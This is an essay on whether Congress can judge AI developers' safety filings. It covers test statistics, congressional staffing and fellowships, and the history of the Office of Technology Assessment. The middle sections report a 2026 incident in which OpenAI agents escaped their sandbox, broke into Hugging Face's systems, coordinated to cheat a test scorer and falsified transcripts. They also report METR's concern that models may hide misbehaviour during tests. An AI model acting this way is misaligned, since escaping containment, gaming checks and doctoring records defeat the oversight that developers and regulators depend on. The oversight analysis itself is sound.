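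A reader should also ask who paid for a study. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, was one of this trial's funders. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design. The researchers had also registered their main question in advance, which made it harder to change the question to suit the results.

### No failures in 50 runs

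Suppose a developer files this sentence with the Under Secretary: "In 50 test runs, the model never went beyond its authorized scope." A model that sometimes fails can still get through 50 runs without failing, so this result doesn't show that the failure rate is zero.

Call the true failure rate *p*. If the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in 50 is (1 − *p*)^50. To find the highest failure rate that the test cannot rule out at the usual 95% level, set that chance to 5%:

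(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

When a test finds no failures, statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to estimate the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. They divide three by the number of runs. With no failures in 50 runs, the upper bound is about 3/50, or 6%.

A model that fails more than 6% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing all 50 test runs, so if a model does pass them all, 6% is a likely upper bound on its failure rate, not an estimate of it. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 50 runs about 61% of the time. If the company ran that model 10,000 times a day, it would fail about 100 of those times. To bring the upper bound down to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure.

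The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. If the testers repeated one prompt 50 times, they learned little about how the system responds to other prompts.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, based on lessons from the Hugging Face attack, of whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, while Astra did so 0% of the time. The drop is large enough that even 50 runs would show a real improvement. But a reader would need the number of runs to estimate how often Astra might still overstep. The comparison also leaves unclear whether Astra, like Sol, ran without those safeguards.

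For the hypothetical filing, a reader should ask at least four more questions:

- Which version of the model did the developer test? A company may test one version and later use another that has had more training. For its evaluation of Sol, METR had access to the final version as well as a "railfree" one, apparently with its guardrails removed.
- Which safeguards were switched on? If filters blocked harmful actions, the result describes the model and its filters together. It reveals little about what a thief could do with stolen weights and no filters.
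- How hard did the testers try to make the model fail? They may have used too few attempts, poor instructions or the wrong tools. The test setup can change results enormously. On a set of unfamiliar games called ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and 62.7% when it couldn't, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. In a test of dangerous abilities, a weak setup produces a reassuringly low score.
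- Could the model recognize that it was in a test? If so, it might behave well there and differently elsewhere. METR saw Sol reason about its test environment.

The answer to the last question could reverse the meaning of the result. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. METR wrote that if later models misbehaved much less, it could become more concerned that they had learned to avoid detection. Fifty clean runs could therefore come from a safer model or from one that hides its misbehaviour better. METR thinks that evaluators cannot tell these apart with ordinary pre-release tests and need deep access to the company's internal systems.

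### One line in an annual report

Legislators may see even less than a sentence about 50 runs. In an anonymized annual report under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 might appear like this:

*Loss of control or unauthorized access: 1 incident. Deaths or injuries: 0.*

This invented line would be accurate and easy to understand, but it would leave out nearly everything a legislator needed to know. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, both independent research organizations, published 91 pages of their own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

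The table draws on OpenAI's technical report, the summary of that report in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). An "agent" here is one running copy of a model that works on a task by itself.

| What a legislator might ask | What the August reports revealed |
|---|---|
| How large was it? | About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack (METR) |
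| Was the public using this model? | The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release (OpenAI) |
| Did the company have warning? | A team saw unauthorized messages and internet access in late May. After an alert on June 27, staff on call advised that the test need not stop (OpenAI) |
| How soon did the company notice the attack? | The break-in ran from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 (OpenAI) |
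| What were the agents trying to do? | Mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could cheat it (METR) |
| Can investigators trust the records? | Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated (METR) |
| Did training contribute? | Complex cheating increased during one training run, which then reinforced it. This may have contributed (OpenAI) |

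These details change what a legislator would do. Because staff had noticed related behaviour weeks before the attack, she might ask why the information didn't reach the people who could act on it, rather than press for better tests as she might have if the attack had come without warning. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. The company resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later.

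Even the count of 1 is open to question. OpenAI's agents also compromised the company's internal systems in June and again between July 13 and 19. An agency might count all of this as one incident or as several, and a reader could not tell which from the total.

The August reports also have gaps. The METR and Redwood investigators spent six days at OpenAI, so they covered only events between June 26 and July 13, and nearly all the records they read dated from July 7 or later. They did not examine the events of May or OpenAI's own investigation. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or try to confirm it, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone. That account is embarrassing enough to be credible, but OpenAI may have admitted some mistakes and left out others.

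The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". METR acknowledged that its wish to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its judgments in drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions. A committee that noticed these limits could ask OpenAI for the June 27 alert, the advice that staff gave in response, and any messages about the behaviour that the team saw in May. A legislator who had only the annual line would not know which company to ask.

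### What a well-briefed generalist can learn

To understand a developer's claims, a reader mostly needs vocabulary and some knowledge of how companies build and test models. She needs to know what weights, agents and safeguards are, and what a measure like the time horizon means. A generalist used to reading tax bills or defence budgets could probably learn enough in a few days of good briefings, but would need regular updates because new terms and tests appear often.

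Checking the evidence requires some knowledge of statistics. A generalist can learn to look for the number of runs or participants, the comparison group and the confidence interval. She can learn the rule of three in minutes, and it shows that 50 clean runs still leave a lot of uncertainty. She can also learn that a result may lack statistical significance simply because the study was small.

The reader would still need a specialist to judge technical choices within the analysis. For recent models, METR found that fitting other reasonable curves would reduce the 50% time horizon, the length of task a model is expected to complete half the time, by up to 35% and could double the horizon for 80% success. Deciding which curve fits best takes statistical training, and deciding whether testers got the most out of a model takes experience of running such tests. Judging a biosecurity filing would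 also take knowledge of laboratory work, since an AI expert may not know which steps novices find hard.

Finding what a developer left out is harder, because the filing gives no direct clue. Checklists can help. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes questions that METR proposed for incident investigations after the Hugging Face attack. They cover which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents deceived people or colluded, whether training had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would address its causes. A generalist could already send these questions to a company.

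She would have more trouble judging the answers. If a company replied that it had retrained the model and the behaviour had stopped, she might accept that as a solution. Someone who had trained models would ask whether the behaviour had stopped or only become harder to detect. Someone who had worked in computer security would ask for the records that alerts usually leave. These habits come from doing the work, so a legislature would have to hire or borrow people who have them.

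Experts also need the underlying evidence. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and estimated in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic had said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached its own threshold, at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. METR's range includes values above and below that threshold.

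Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that, before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR conceded that readers had to trust its judgment more than was ideal, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret the data. A legislator could follow this dispute with a good briefing, but to judge for herself who was right, she would need the unredacted report and an adviser who could work through the data with her.

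## How much technical expertise does Congress have, and what do fellowships add?

Congress employs some people who could help a legislator work through an unredacted report, but nobody publishes a count of them. House and Senate payroll records list names, job titles and pay, but not whether an aide has trained a model or run a safety test. The public evidence comes mostly from members' biographies and fellowship programmes, which place technical experts in Congress for a year or two with outside funding.

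### Members and their permanent staff

A few members have enough training to read parts of a filing themselves. Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act, earned his degree in artificial intelligence in the 1990s. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, was a particle physicist before entering politics. Don Beyer, a 76-year-old Virginia Democrat, went back to school for a master's degree in machine learning, as Otterbein, Solender and Kight reported in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (2026).

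Unlike their advisers, these members don't need a clearance to read a classified filing. But Obernolte's degree predates today's language models, and Foster's training would probably help him more to interpret a confidence interval than to judge whether testers had tried hard enough to make a model fail. All three also have other bills, committees and constituents, so they may not have time to read a 91-page investigation.

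Most members depend on staff for technical expertise. Committee staff matter most for confidential filings, because a committee can usually obtain trade secrets that a single member can't. In 1995 House Republicans cut the chamber's committee staff by a third, as part of the same push for smaller government that closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology. The Government Accountability Office now has a science and technology team of more than 100 people, but it serves all of Congress rather than any one committee.

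Samuel Hammond directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning think tank. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, he describes aides who come to him with no instructions beyond "my boss wants to do something on AI." He thinks Congress is short of technical talent, especially among Republicans. FAI trains congressional staff in AI policy, so Hammond has an interest in reporting a shortage, but the aides' requests suggest that at least some offices have nobody in-house to ask.

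Pay makes such people hard to hire. Many of those who understand advanced AI best work for the companies that build it, and Transformer reports that Congress could not match the salaries and stock that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic or Nvidia can offer. Congress could still spend more. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute points out that the legislative branch costs very little compared with the rest of the government, and that Congress sets its own budget. But voters often assume that Congress has too many staff, so few politicians want to argue for more.

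Congress also loses some of its experts through elections. Aides in a member's personal office lose their jobs when the member retires or is defeated. When a chamber changes hands, as both will in January 2027, the new minority party usually has to cut its committee staff. An adviser who has spent two years learning how one developer tests its models may then leave just as the next quarterly filing arrives.

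The nearest thing to a count of technical staff in Congress comes from TechCongress, a nonprofit that runs one of the main fellowships. According to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025), 35 of its former fellows had taken full-time jobs as congressional staff by December 2025. Even if all 35 still worked there, each for a different member, about 93% of Congress's 535 voting members would not employ one. Some work for committees, where they can help more than one member, and many don't specialize in AI. The figure also omits technical staff who reached Congress by other routes, so it is a better measure of how thinly TechCongress's former fellows are spread than of how many experts Congress has.

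### Do overseers need to use AI?

In September 2026, more than two dozen members of Congress and governors told Axios that they had never or rarely used AI. Some hold posts that matter for AI oversight. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on House Energy and Commerce, which has the FRONTIER Act before it, said he didn't think he had ever personally used AI. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on House Appropriations, said she needed a "primer on AI". Both could become committee chairs in January. Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of Senate Armed Services, answered "Heavens no" when asked if he used AI.

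These were interviews rather than a representative survey, and the total includes governors as well as members of Congress, so it can't be used to calculate a percentage for Congress. Other members told the same reporters that they used AI constantly. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, said he used it for everything and couldn't believe that any senator didn't.

A survey from April gives a very different impression. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reported that 69% of Republican policymakers and 57% of Democratic ones used AI daily, while 5% of Republicans and 13% of Democrats didn't use it in their daily work. Much of the difference may be because "policymakers" can include staff and officials as well as elected members, and aides may be using AI every day for members who have never tried it.

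Senate aides can't use the most capable kind of AI tool, however. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) describes a message sent to staff in the spring by the Senate's sergeant at arms, who oversees the chamber's cybersecurity. The message approved three chatbots, from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, but no agents such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, which carry out tasks on a user's computer. The approved tools also can't reach Senate email or shared files on their own.

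The restriction has an obvious security purpose, since an agent with access to a senator's files could leak them. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute accepted that the risk was significant but told NPR that it wasn't the best reason for withholding approval. He blamed Senate incentives that hold back change. Adam Kovacevich, head of the tech industry policy group Chamber of Progress, called security a pretext and noted that large companies with sensitive customer data use these tools successfully. A Senate staffer said that officials were vetting advanced tools for specific uses but gave no timeline.

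Some members think anyone who oversees AI ought to use it regularly. An unnamed House Democrat told Axios that overseeing AI without doing so was absurd. Pallone replied through a spokesperson that people don't need to take heroin to know that the government should regulate it. Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, said he had read a lot about AI and trusted his own judgment more.

The New Republic defends the non-users on broader grounds. It argues that Congress makes laws about war and farming without expecting every member to have been a soldier or a farmer, and that nobody objects when members who have never been to space oversee NASA. On this view, members need help finding out which of the many claims they hear are true.

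For confidential filings, this reply is mostly right. A senator could use a chatbot every day and still not know that 50 clean test runs leave room for a 6% failure rate. But some experience would help her understand what a filing describes. Kaine said the only AI use he was somewhat familiar with was a tool that summarizes email chains and often gets them wrong. Someone with only that experience might find it hard to believe that copies of a model could coordinate an attack on another company. An aide who had watched an agent write code, run into a problem and try another approach would find it easier to believe, and might know to ask what the agent had permission to do. The Senate's rules make it harder for aides to get this experience at work.

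### Lobbyists and company briefings

Congress gets plenty of advice about AI from people with a stake in its decisions. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying and Google spent $16.5 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million, according to Transformer. These totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on, and Meta and Google have many interests besides AI. Large technology companies were already spending heavily before AI became a major issue in Congress. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million in 2022, as Lazzaro (2023) noted in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*.

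TechCongress placed 15 fellows in 2026. Paying all of them its highest stipend, $96,750, would have cost less than $1.5 million. The four companies spent more than 30 times as much on lobbying in 2025.

Companies also brief legislators directly, and Transformer reports that these briefings fill gaps in Congress's own expertise. An accurate briefing can still mislead. Nvidia, for example, knows a great deal about computer chips, but its revenue depends on the rules about who may buy them. Kosar says legislators need someone who can help them understand "what they're not being told".

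Checking a claim is especially hard when it appears in a confidential filing, because a congressional aide can't phone a professor or a rival company to ask whether it is plausible. The only ones able to explain the filing may be the developer, which wants to look safe, and the agency that received it, which wants to look competent.

More outside advice wouldn't necessarily help. The New Republic describes lawmakers as inundated by think tanks, trade associations and lobbyists, and reports that one member complained in 2019 that politically neutral information was hard to find. Fellowships are meant to address this by placing a technical expert in the member's office, where the member can privately ask for help judging everyone else's claims.

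### How fellowships work

TechCongress says it has placed nearly 140 technologists in Congress since 2015. It looks for people who have worked in fields such as computer science, engineering or cybersecurity and can explain technical ideas. According to its *Application & Fellowship Resources*, reviewers first read applications without the candidates' names, then hold two rounds of interviews and check references. Early-career fellows have two to six years of experience, and senior fellows have at least eight.

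Fellows receive their pay from TechCongress rather than Congress. For the 2026 group, the program offered stipends at an annual rate of $73,500 for early-career fellows and $96,750 for senior fellows, plus help with health insurance and moving costs. Fellows spend three weeks learning how Congress works and another three meeting offices that might host them. They choose an office with TechCongress's help and then report to a senior aide there.

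Fellows do much the same work as permanent staff. TechCongress lists their tasks as research, drafting legislation, educating members and preparing hearings or investigations. Some fellows have also written oversight letters, so a fellow could draft the questions that a committee sends to a developer. But fellows are also learning how Congress works, and TechCongress judges their success partly by what they learn.

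TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists placements for 15 fellows in 2026. The organization had planned to recruit up to 20. Five fellows went to personal offices in the House, five to personal offices in the Senate, and five to House committees. Nine have AI in their job descriptions, though some of those jobs concern its effects on energy or work. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who is revising the FRONTIER Act, has a fellow, but he works on consumer protection and privacy.

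Of the four committees that would receive emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act, only House Judiciary took a TechCongress fellow in 2026. She worked on AI for the Democratic minority during an early-career term that ran from January to October. Democrats take control of the committee, and gain its subpoena power, in January 2027. She will have left by then unless the committee has hired her.

The Horizon Fellowship lasts up to two years, longer than TechCongress's. It is run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places experts in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, an online discussion for applicants, puts the programme's first two groups at 15 and 20 fellows. By July 2026 it had more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons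 Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Horizon pays fellows from $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year, according to its call for 2027 applicants, so it can afford more experienced people than TechCongress can. Fellows also get ten weeks of training.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to Congress since 1973. Its fellows come from many fields. This could help with filings about biological risk, because a laboratory scientist may notice problems that an AI expert would miss. AAAS has also run a "rapid response" programme of 10- to 12-month placements in congressional offices.

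FAI instead trains people who already work in government. Its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship is for mid-career staff in Congress and the administration. FAI also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Stanford University's AI institute holds an annual boot camp for congressional staff.

A clear advantage of training existing staff is that they don't have to leave when the course ends. A course can teach an aide what a time horizon is and which answers to distrust, but a short one can't replace years of building or testing models. An aide who learns about AI partly by visiting AI companies will also hear the companies' side of the argument.

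### Do fellows stay in Congress?

A fellow who leaves after a year takes most of her knowledge with her, so a programme's long-term value depends on how many stay. TechCongress had placed 130 fellows by December 2025, and 35 of them (27%) became full-time staff. About a third of its fellows stay in government, including the executive branch, another third go to think tanks or civil society groups, and a third return to industry, usually in policy roles.

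Five fellows from the 2025 group took permanent jobs in Congress. Two joined committees, one as a technical policy adviser to Senate Homeland Security. The other three work for individual members, so their jobs last only as long as those members stay in office.

Horizon's record looks better, but by a measure much broader than working in Congress. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written for potential donors, reports that every fellow who completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. A former fellow at a think tank would count as a success, but she could not read a confidential filing unless a committee invited her in.

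These figures come from the programmes and their supporters, and they don't show whether offices with a fellow oversee companies any better. Simply comparing offices with and without fellows wouldn't show this either, because members who ask for technologists probably care more about technology to begin with. A stronger test would compare offices that got a fellow with similar offices that wanted one but didn't get one. Researchers could give both groups the same redacted filing and compare the questions they send back.

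Kosar thinks fellowships do some good, especially when they persuade skilled people to stay in government. But he asks why Congress relies on the private sector for brainpower "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". The question is more pressing now that the work includes quarterly filings. To notice that a developer has quietly dropped a test, someone has to remember what it reported last time, and a fellow on a ten-month term would see three or four reports at most.

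### Who pays, and does it matter?

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The reporting focused on Horizon. According to Lazzaro's account of the article, the three senators who led Chuck Schumer's work on AI each had one of these fellows. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was working on a plan to license AI developers, had one who came directly from OpenAI. Others worked for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

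Critics told Politico that the network was steering Washington towards the long-term dangers of AI and away from rules that would restrict companies sooner. Lazzaro described the effort as an attempt by Silicon Valley to influence the government quietly from the inside. She said the arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay for such fellows.

This criticism combines two worries about how fellows would read a company's filing. A fellow whose funder fears an AI catastrophe might judge a developer's reassurances too harshly, while one who recently worked for that developer, or still owns its stock, might judge them too generously. The first worry is somewhat weaker than it was in 2023, because the law now requires, or may soon require, companies to report on loss of control and theft of model weights, and Congress needs people who have studied those subjects. But Blumenthal's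 office would have had good reason to keep a fellow who had just left OpenAI from working on an OpenAI filing.

TechCongress tries to guard against both problems. It says it accepts no more than 20% of its budget from any one funder and gives funders no say in who becomes a fellow or where the fellow works. It doesn't take positions on policy and aims to serve both parties equally. Fellows must sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest, including from past or future work or the finances of a partner or dependants. They must also follow congressional ethics rules and may have to disclose their finances. The 20% limit stops any single donor from dominating, but several donors with similar views could still supply most of the money.

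Horizon says it takes no money from governments or corporations, according to fundsforNGOs. It also says that the offices hosting its fellows direct their work. An office can ignore a fellow's advice or end the placement. But a busy member with no other AI expert may be unable to tell when the advice is slanted, which is the same problem she has with lobbyists.

A ban on corporate money also doesn't exclude individuals who own shares in AI companies. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. The largest source was Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, which works closely with Open Philanthropy. It gave $11.8 million, or 39% of the total, which is nearly twice the share that TechCongress would accept from one funder. Another $14 million,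 almost half of the total, came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which distribute money for donors who can remain anonymous, so the public can't identify the original donors from these filings.

None of this shows that a particular fellow gave bad advice. A committee could reduce the risk by asking each fellow about past employers, stock and job offers before assigning her a developer's filing. It could also have a permanent aide check her conclusions, if it had one with the right training.

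### Can fellows get clearances?

TechCongress doesn't require a security clearance, but it warns applicants that committees whose work requires one may be reluctant to host fellows without one. Some fellows still work on national security. In 2026, one advised the House Foreign Affairs Committee on export controls and another advised the House committee on competition with China, though plenty of work on those subjects is unclassified.

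The Senate's rules reserve a place in each senator's office for a cleared fellow or an official on loan. In the House, it is less clear whether a fellow paid by an outside nonprofit could take one of a member's two clearance places. Any fellow who did would be barred from sensitive compartmented information, as the member's other aides are.

In the House, the wait of a year or more for a clearance may matter more than the rules. The table shows how much time a fellow would have left if she applied on her first day in a House office, waited exactly a year and couldn't extend her placement.

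| Fellowship | Time in the office | Time left after a year's wait |
|---|---|---|
| TechCongress, early-career | About 8½ months | None |
| TechCongress, senior | About 10½ months | None |
| AAAS rapid response | 10 to 12 months | None |
| Horizon, one-year placement | Up to 12 months | None |
| Horizon, two-year placement | Up to 24 months | Up to 12 months |

Most fellows would therefore leave before a House clearance came through, though a two-year Horizon fellow might be able to use one for a year. A programme could also start the process before the fellow arrived. The Defense Department handles clearances routinely, so it would be well placed to do this for the Technology and National Security Fellowship, which it runs jointly with Congress. Congress created the fellowship in the defence bill for 2020. Its first full group of recent science and engineering graduates was due in autumn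 2021, according to TechCongress' *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021).

Fellows could be more useful with filings that contain trade secrets but nothing classified, since they would need only the committee's permission to read them. But about a third of TechCongress fellows go on to jobs in industry, and a developer might reasonably object to showing an account of its unreleased model to someone who could soon work for a competitor. The committee could ask fellows to promise not to join a rival developer for a year or two after the fellowship. Some of the best-qualified candidates would probably refuse, since many of them would want to work next at the companies that train frontier models.

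## What did the Office of Technology Assessment do, and why was it abolished?

From 1974 to 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied science and technology for congressional committees. Its experts didn't leave after a year, and they had no client to please other than Congress. Republicans closed the office to save $22 million a year. People who want Congress to oversee AI more closely often propose bringing it back.

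### Why Congress created it

In the mid-1960s, a House science subcommittee began holding hearings on how Congress could learn about the risks of new technologies, according to the opening statements in *Experts Needed* (2020), the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's record of a 2019 hearing. In 1969 the National Academy of Sciences told the full committee that the country could study the likely consequences of a development in advance, instead of giving up technology or pursuing it without control. The academy called this "technology assessment".

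In 1972, Congress passed the Technology Assessment Act, which created the Office of Technology Assessment to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Congress also wanted a counterpart to the president's science advisers, according to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019).

### How a study worked

The Technology Assessment Board, made up of senators and representatives from both parties, directed OTA's work. A study usually began with a letter from a committee chair. The board or OTA's director could also start one, but an ordinary member of Congress could not (Graves and Schuman 2020, *Science, Technology, and Democracy*). Committees asked for many more studies than OTA could carry out.

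OTA's staff then gathered the existing research, talked to people with a stake in the question and hired contractors for specialist work. A panel of outside experts and interested parties criticized the study as it progressed, and other outsiders reviewed drafts. OTA took sole responsibility for the final text, so being named in the report didn't mean a panel member agreed with it. The report described Congress's options and what might follow from each, but did not recommend one.

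A full assessment took 18 months on average and could run to hundreds of pages. At its peak, OTA had a budget of $22 million (about $37 million in 2019 dollars) and around 140 full-time employees, with contractors bringing the total to just over 200. The science committee's chair put OTA's output at 700 reports, while Coates, in *Can The Office Of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*, gives nearly 800. Dividing the peak budget by 35 to 40 reports a year gives roughly $600,000 per report. Individual studies could cost much more or less than this, since OTA's earlier budgets were smaller and its reports varied widely in length.

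### Markers in explosives

In 1979 the Senate considered a bill that would have required manufacturers to add markers called taggants to explosives and gunpowder. Identification taggants were tiny coded plastic chips. If they survived a blast, police could collect them from the debris and get a list of the last legal buyers of that batch. Detection taggants would give off a vapour that an airport machine could sense. Police generally liked the idea, while manufacturers said taggants would be ineffective, unsafe and too expensive.

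On May 7, Senators Abraham Ribicoff and Jacob Javits wrote to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) on behalf of the Governmental Affairs Committee. They asked whether taggants were safe, whether they would survive an explosion, what they would cost and how much they would help the police. They wanted a report by August 6. OTA's *Taggants in Explosives* (1980) came out the following April, eight months late.

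Both sides sat on the 20-member advisory panel, which included executives from Du Pont and other explosives companies, an official of the National Rifle Association, an FBI agent, police officers and a representative of airline pilots. OTA mostly reviewed existing research, but it ran a few tests of its own on bombed cars because earlier tests had produced contradictory results on whether investigators could recover taggants. It also surveyed about 950 members of a police chiefs' association. It used the answers cautiously because only about 15% replied and it had slightly misdescribed the taggants to them.

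OTA concluded that taggants would help police against most bombers, though perhaps not the most sophisticated ones. Tests found no problem with dynamite or black powder, but the identification taggants reacted with one brand of smokeless powder and one booster explosive at high temperatures and concentrations. OTA advised against adding them to those products until the problem was resolved.

The two sides' cost estimates were far apart, partly because they read the bill differently. Manufacturers assumed it covered blasting agents, the bulk explosives that mines use in huge quantities. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, and Firearms (ATF), which was developing taggants, planned to leave those out. OTA estimated that a moderate programme without blasting agents would cost about $45 million a year. A much larger one that included them, changed the codes more often and used more detection machines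 would cost $268 million. From these estimates, legislators could see that part of the dispute over cost was about which explosives to tag.

OTA couldn't settle whether bombers would find ways around the system. Almost all the explosives experts said they could, but almost all the police and terrorism experts said most wouldn't bother. OTA agreed with the police, but it called this a judgment and gave the industry's objections in a separate section on continuing controversies.

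It then offered Congress three options:

- require taggants, and set up a procedure to decide when they were ready
- wait for ATF to finish developing them
- drop the legislation and look for other ways to stop bombers.

Congress chose not to require taggants and stopped funding ATF's research on them, according to the National Research Council's *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998). Without that research, ATF could not resolve the safety questions OTA had raised. The manufacturers got the result they wanted, but The New Republic argues that OTA gave legislators a reason for it that didn't depend on the manufacturers' claims. Legislators may also have given in to lobbying, and the outcome alone can't show whether that or OTA's work mattered more.

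Later evidence gives OTA's judgment some support. Switzerland required taggants in 1980. The National Research Council reports that between 1984 and 1994, Swiss police solved 44% of bombings in which they recovered taggants and 16% of those in which they didn't. Taggants may not account for all of this difference, since a bombing that leaves taggants behind may leave other clues too. Tagging was also easier in Switzerland because it had only three explosives manufacturers and no mining industry.

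### Lie detectors

In February 1983, the chairman and senior minority member of the House Government Operations Committee asked OTA to review the evidence on polygraphs, or lie detectors. The Reagan administration expanded their use later that year. In March, a presidential directive let agencies require polygraph tests when investigating leaks of classified information. In October, a further policy let them screen any employee with access to highly classified material.

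The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) completed *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) for a congressional committee in nine months, half the time of a typical assessment. It saved time by covering only what the committee had asked about, the scientific evidence, and leaving out privacy, ethics and constitutional law. The advisory panel included the president of a polygraph company, academic psychologists and a public employees' union official.

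OTA found that the evidence for polygraph testing depended on how examiners used it. In a criminal investigation, they question a few suspects about a known crime. Ten studies of real investigations met OTA's minimum standards. On average, examiners correctly identified 86% of guilty people and 76% of innocent ones, but in one study they cleared only 12.5% of the innocent. In security screening, examiners test employees whom nobody suspects of a particular offence. OTA found only four relevant studies, and they did not establish that screening worked.

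OTA also explained why even an accurate test could fail at screening. Let *b* be the share of employees who are guilty and *s* the test's accuracy for guilty and innocent people alike. The share of people who fail the test and are actually guilty is:

*s*·*b* / (*s*·*b* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*))

If one employee in 1,000 leaks secrets and the test is 95% accurate, testing all 1,000 would probably catch the leaker, but about 50 innocent colleagues would fail too. About 2% of those who failed would therefore be leakers. At 99% accuracy, about ten innocent employees would fail. These figures were hypothetical, and the National Security Agency said that it had very few false positives in practice and relied mainly on what people admitted during the interview.

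The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) told OTA that it had classified research supporting its use of polygraphs. OTA didn't review that research, so its conclusions covered only the unclassified evidence. No other agency claimed to have classified research on polygraphs.

The New Republic reports that Congress placed a moratorium on the administration's expansion of polygraph testing while it considered the evidence. Congress drew on OTA's findings again for the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which bars most private employers from using lie detectors. OTA's conclusions probably met less resistance because the Government Operations Committee had already found the evidence for polygraphs inadequate in 1965 and 1976.

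### How Congress closed OTA

In the 1994 elections, Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years after promising to cut wasteful spending. The new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, wanted to eliminate one of Congress's own agencies before making deeper cuts in the executive branch. The House's 1995 bill to fund the legislative branch included no money for OTA.

On June 21, Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to save OTA. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican and former head of the glassmaker Corning, offered a cheaper plan that would move OTA into the Congressional Research Service and cut its budget from $22 million to $15 million. The House voted 228 to 201 to substitute Houghton's plan for Fazio's, then rejected the amended proposal, 214 to 213. Democrats accused the Republican leadership of ignoring two Democratic members who were trying to vote. The next day, leaders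 agreed to set the result aside and vote again, and Houghton's plan passed, 220 to 204, according to *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), from the American Institute of Physics.

The Senate's version of the bill abolished OTA. On July 20, Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, tried to save it with an amendment that also had Republican sponsors, including Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens. The amendment would have kept OTA's functions going on $15 million, according to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995). COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reports that the Senate killed the amendment by voting 54 to 45 to table it.

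James Billington, the Librarian of Congress, also fought Houghton's plan to move OTA into the Congressional Research Service, which is part of the library. Graves and Schuman suggest that he may have feared for the library's budget.

On July 27, negotiators from the two chambers agreed to close OTA. House negotiators gave up the $15 million the House had approved. Under the usual procedure, members could then only accept or reject the whole bill, and few would block funding for all of Congress to save one small office. The agreement included $6,115,000 to shut OTA down, with severance pay for its staff (Congressional Record, 1995).

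Houghton thanked OTA's staff on "behalf of all the Members of this body" in *In Memoriam* (1995), a tribute dated September 28. OTA closed its doors the next day. The final appropriations act became law on November 19, and work to shut down the office continued into 1996.

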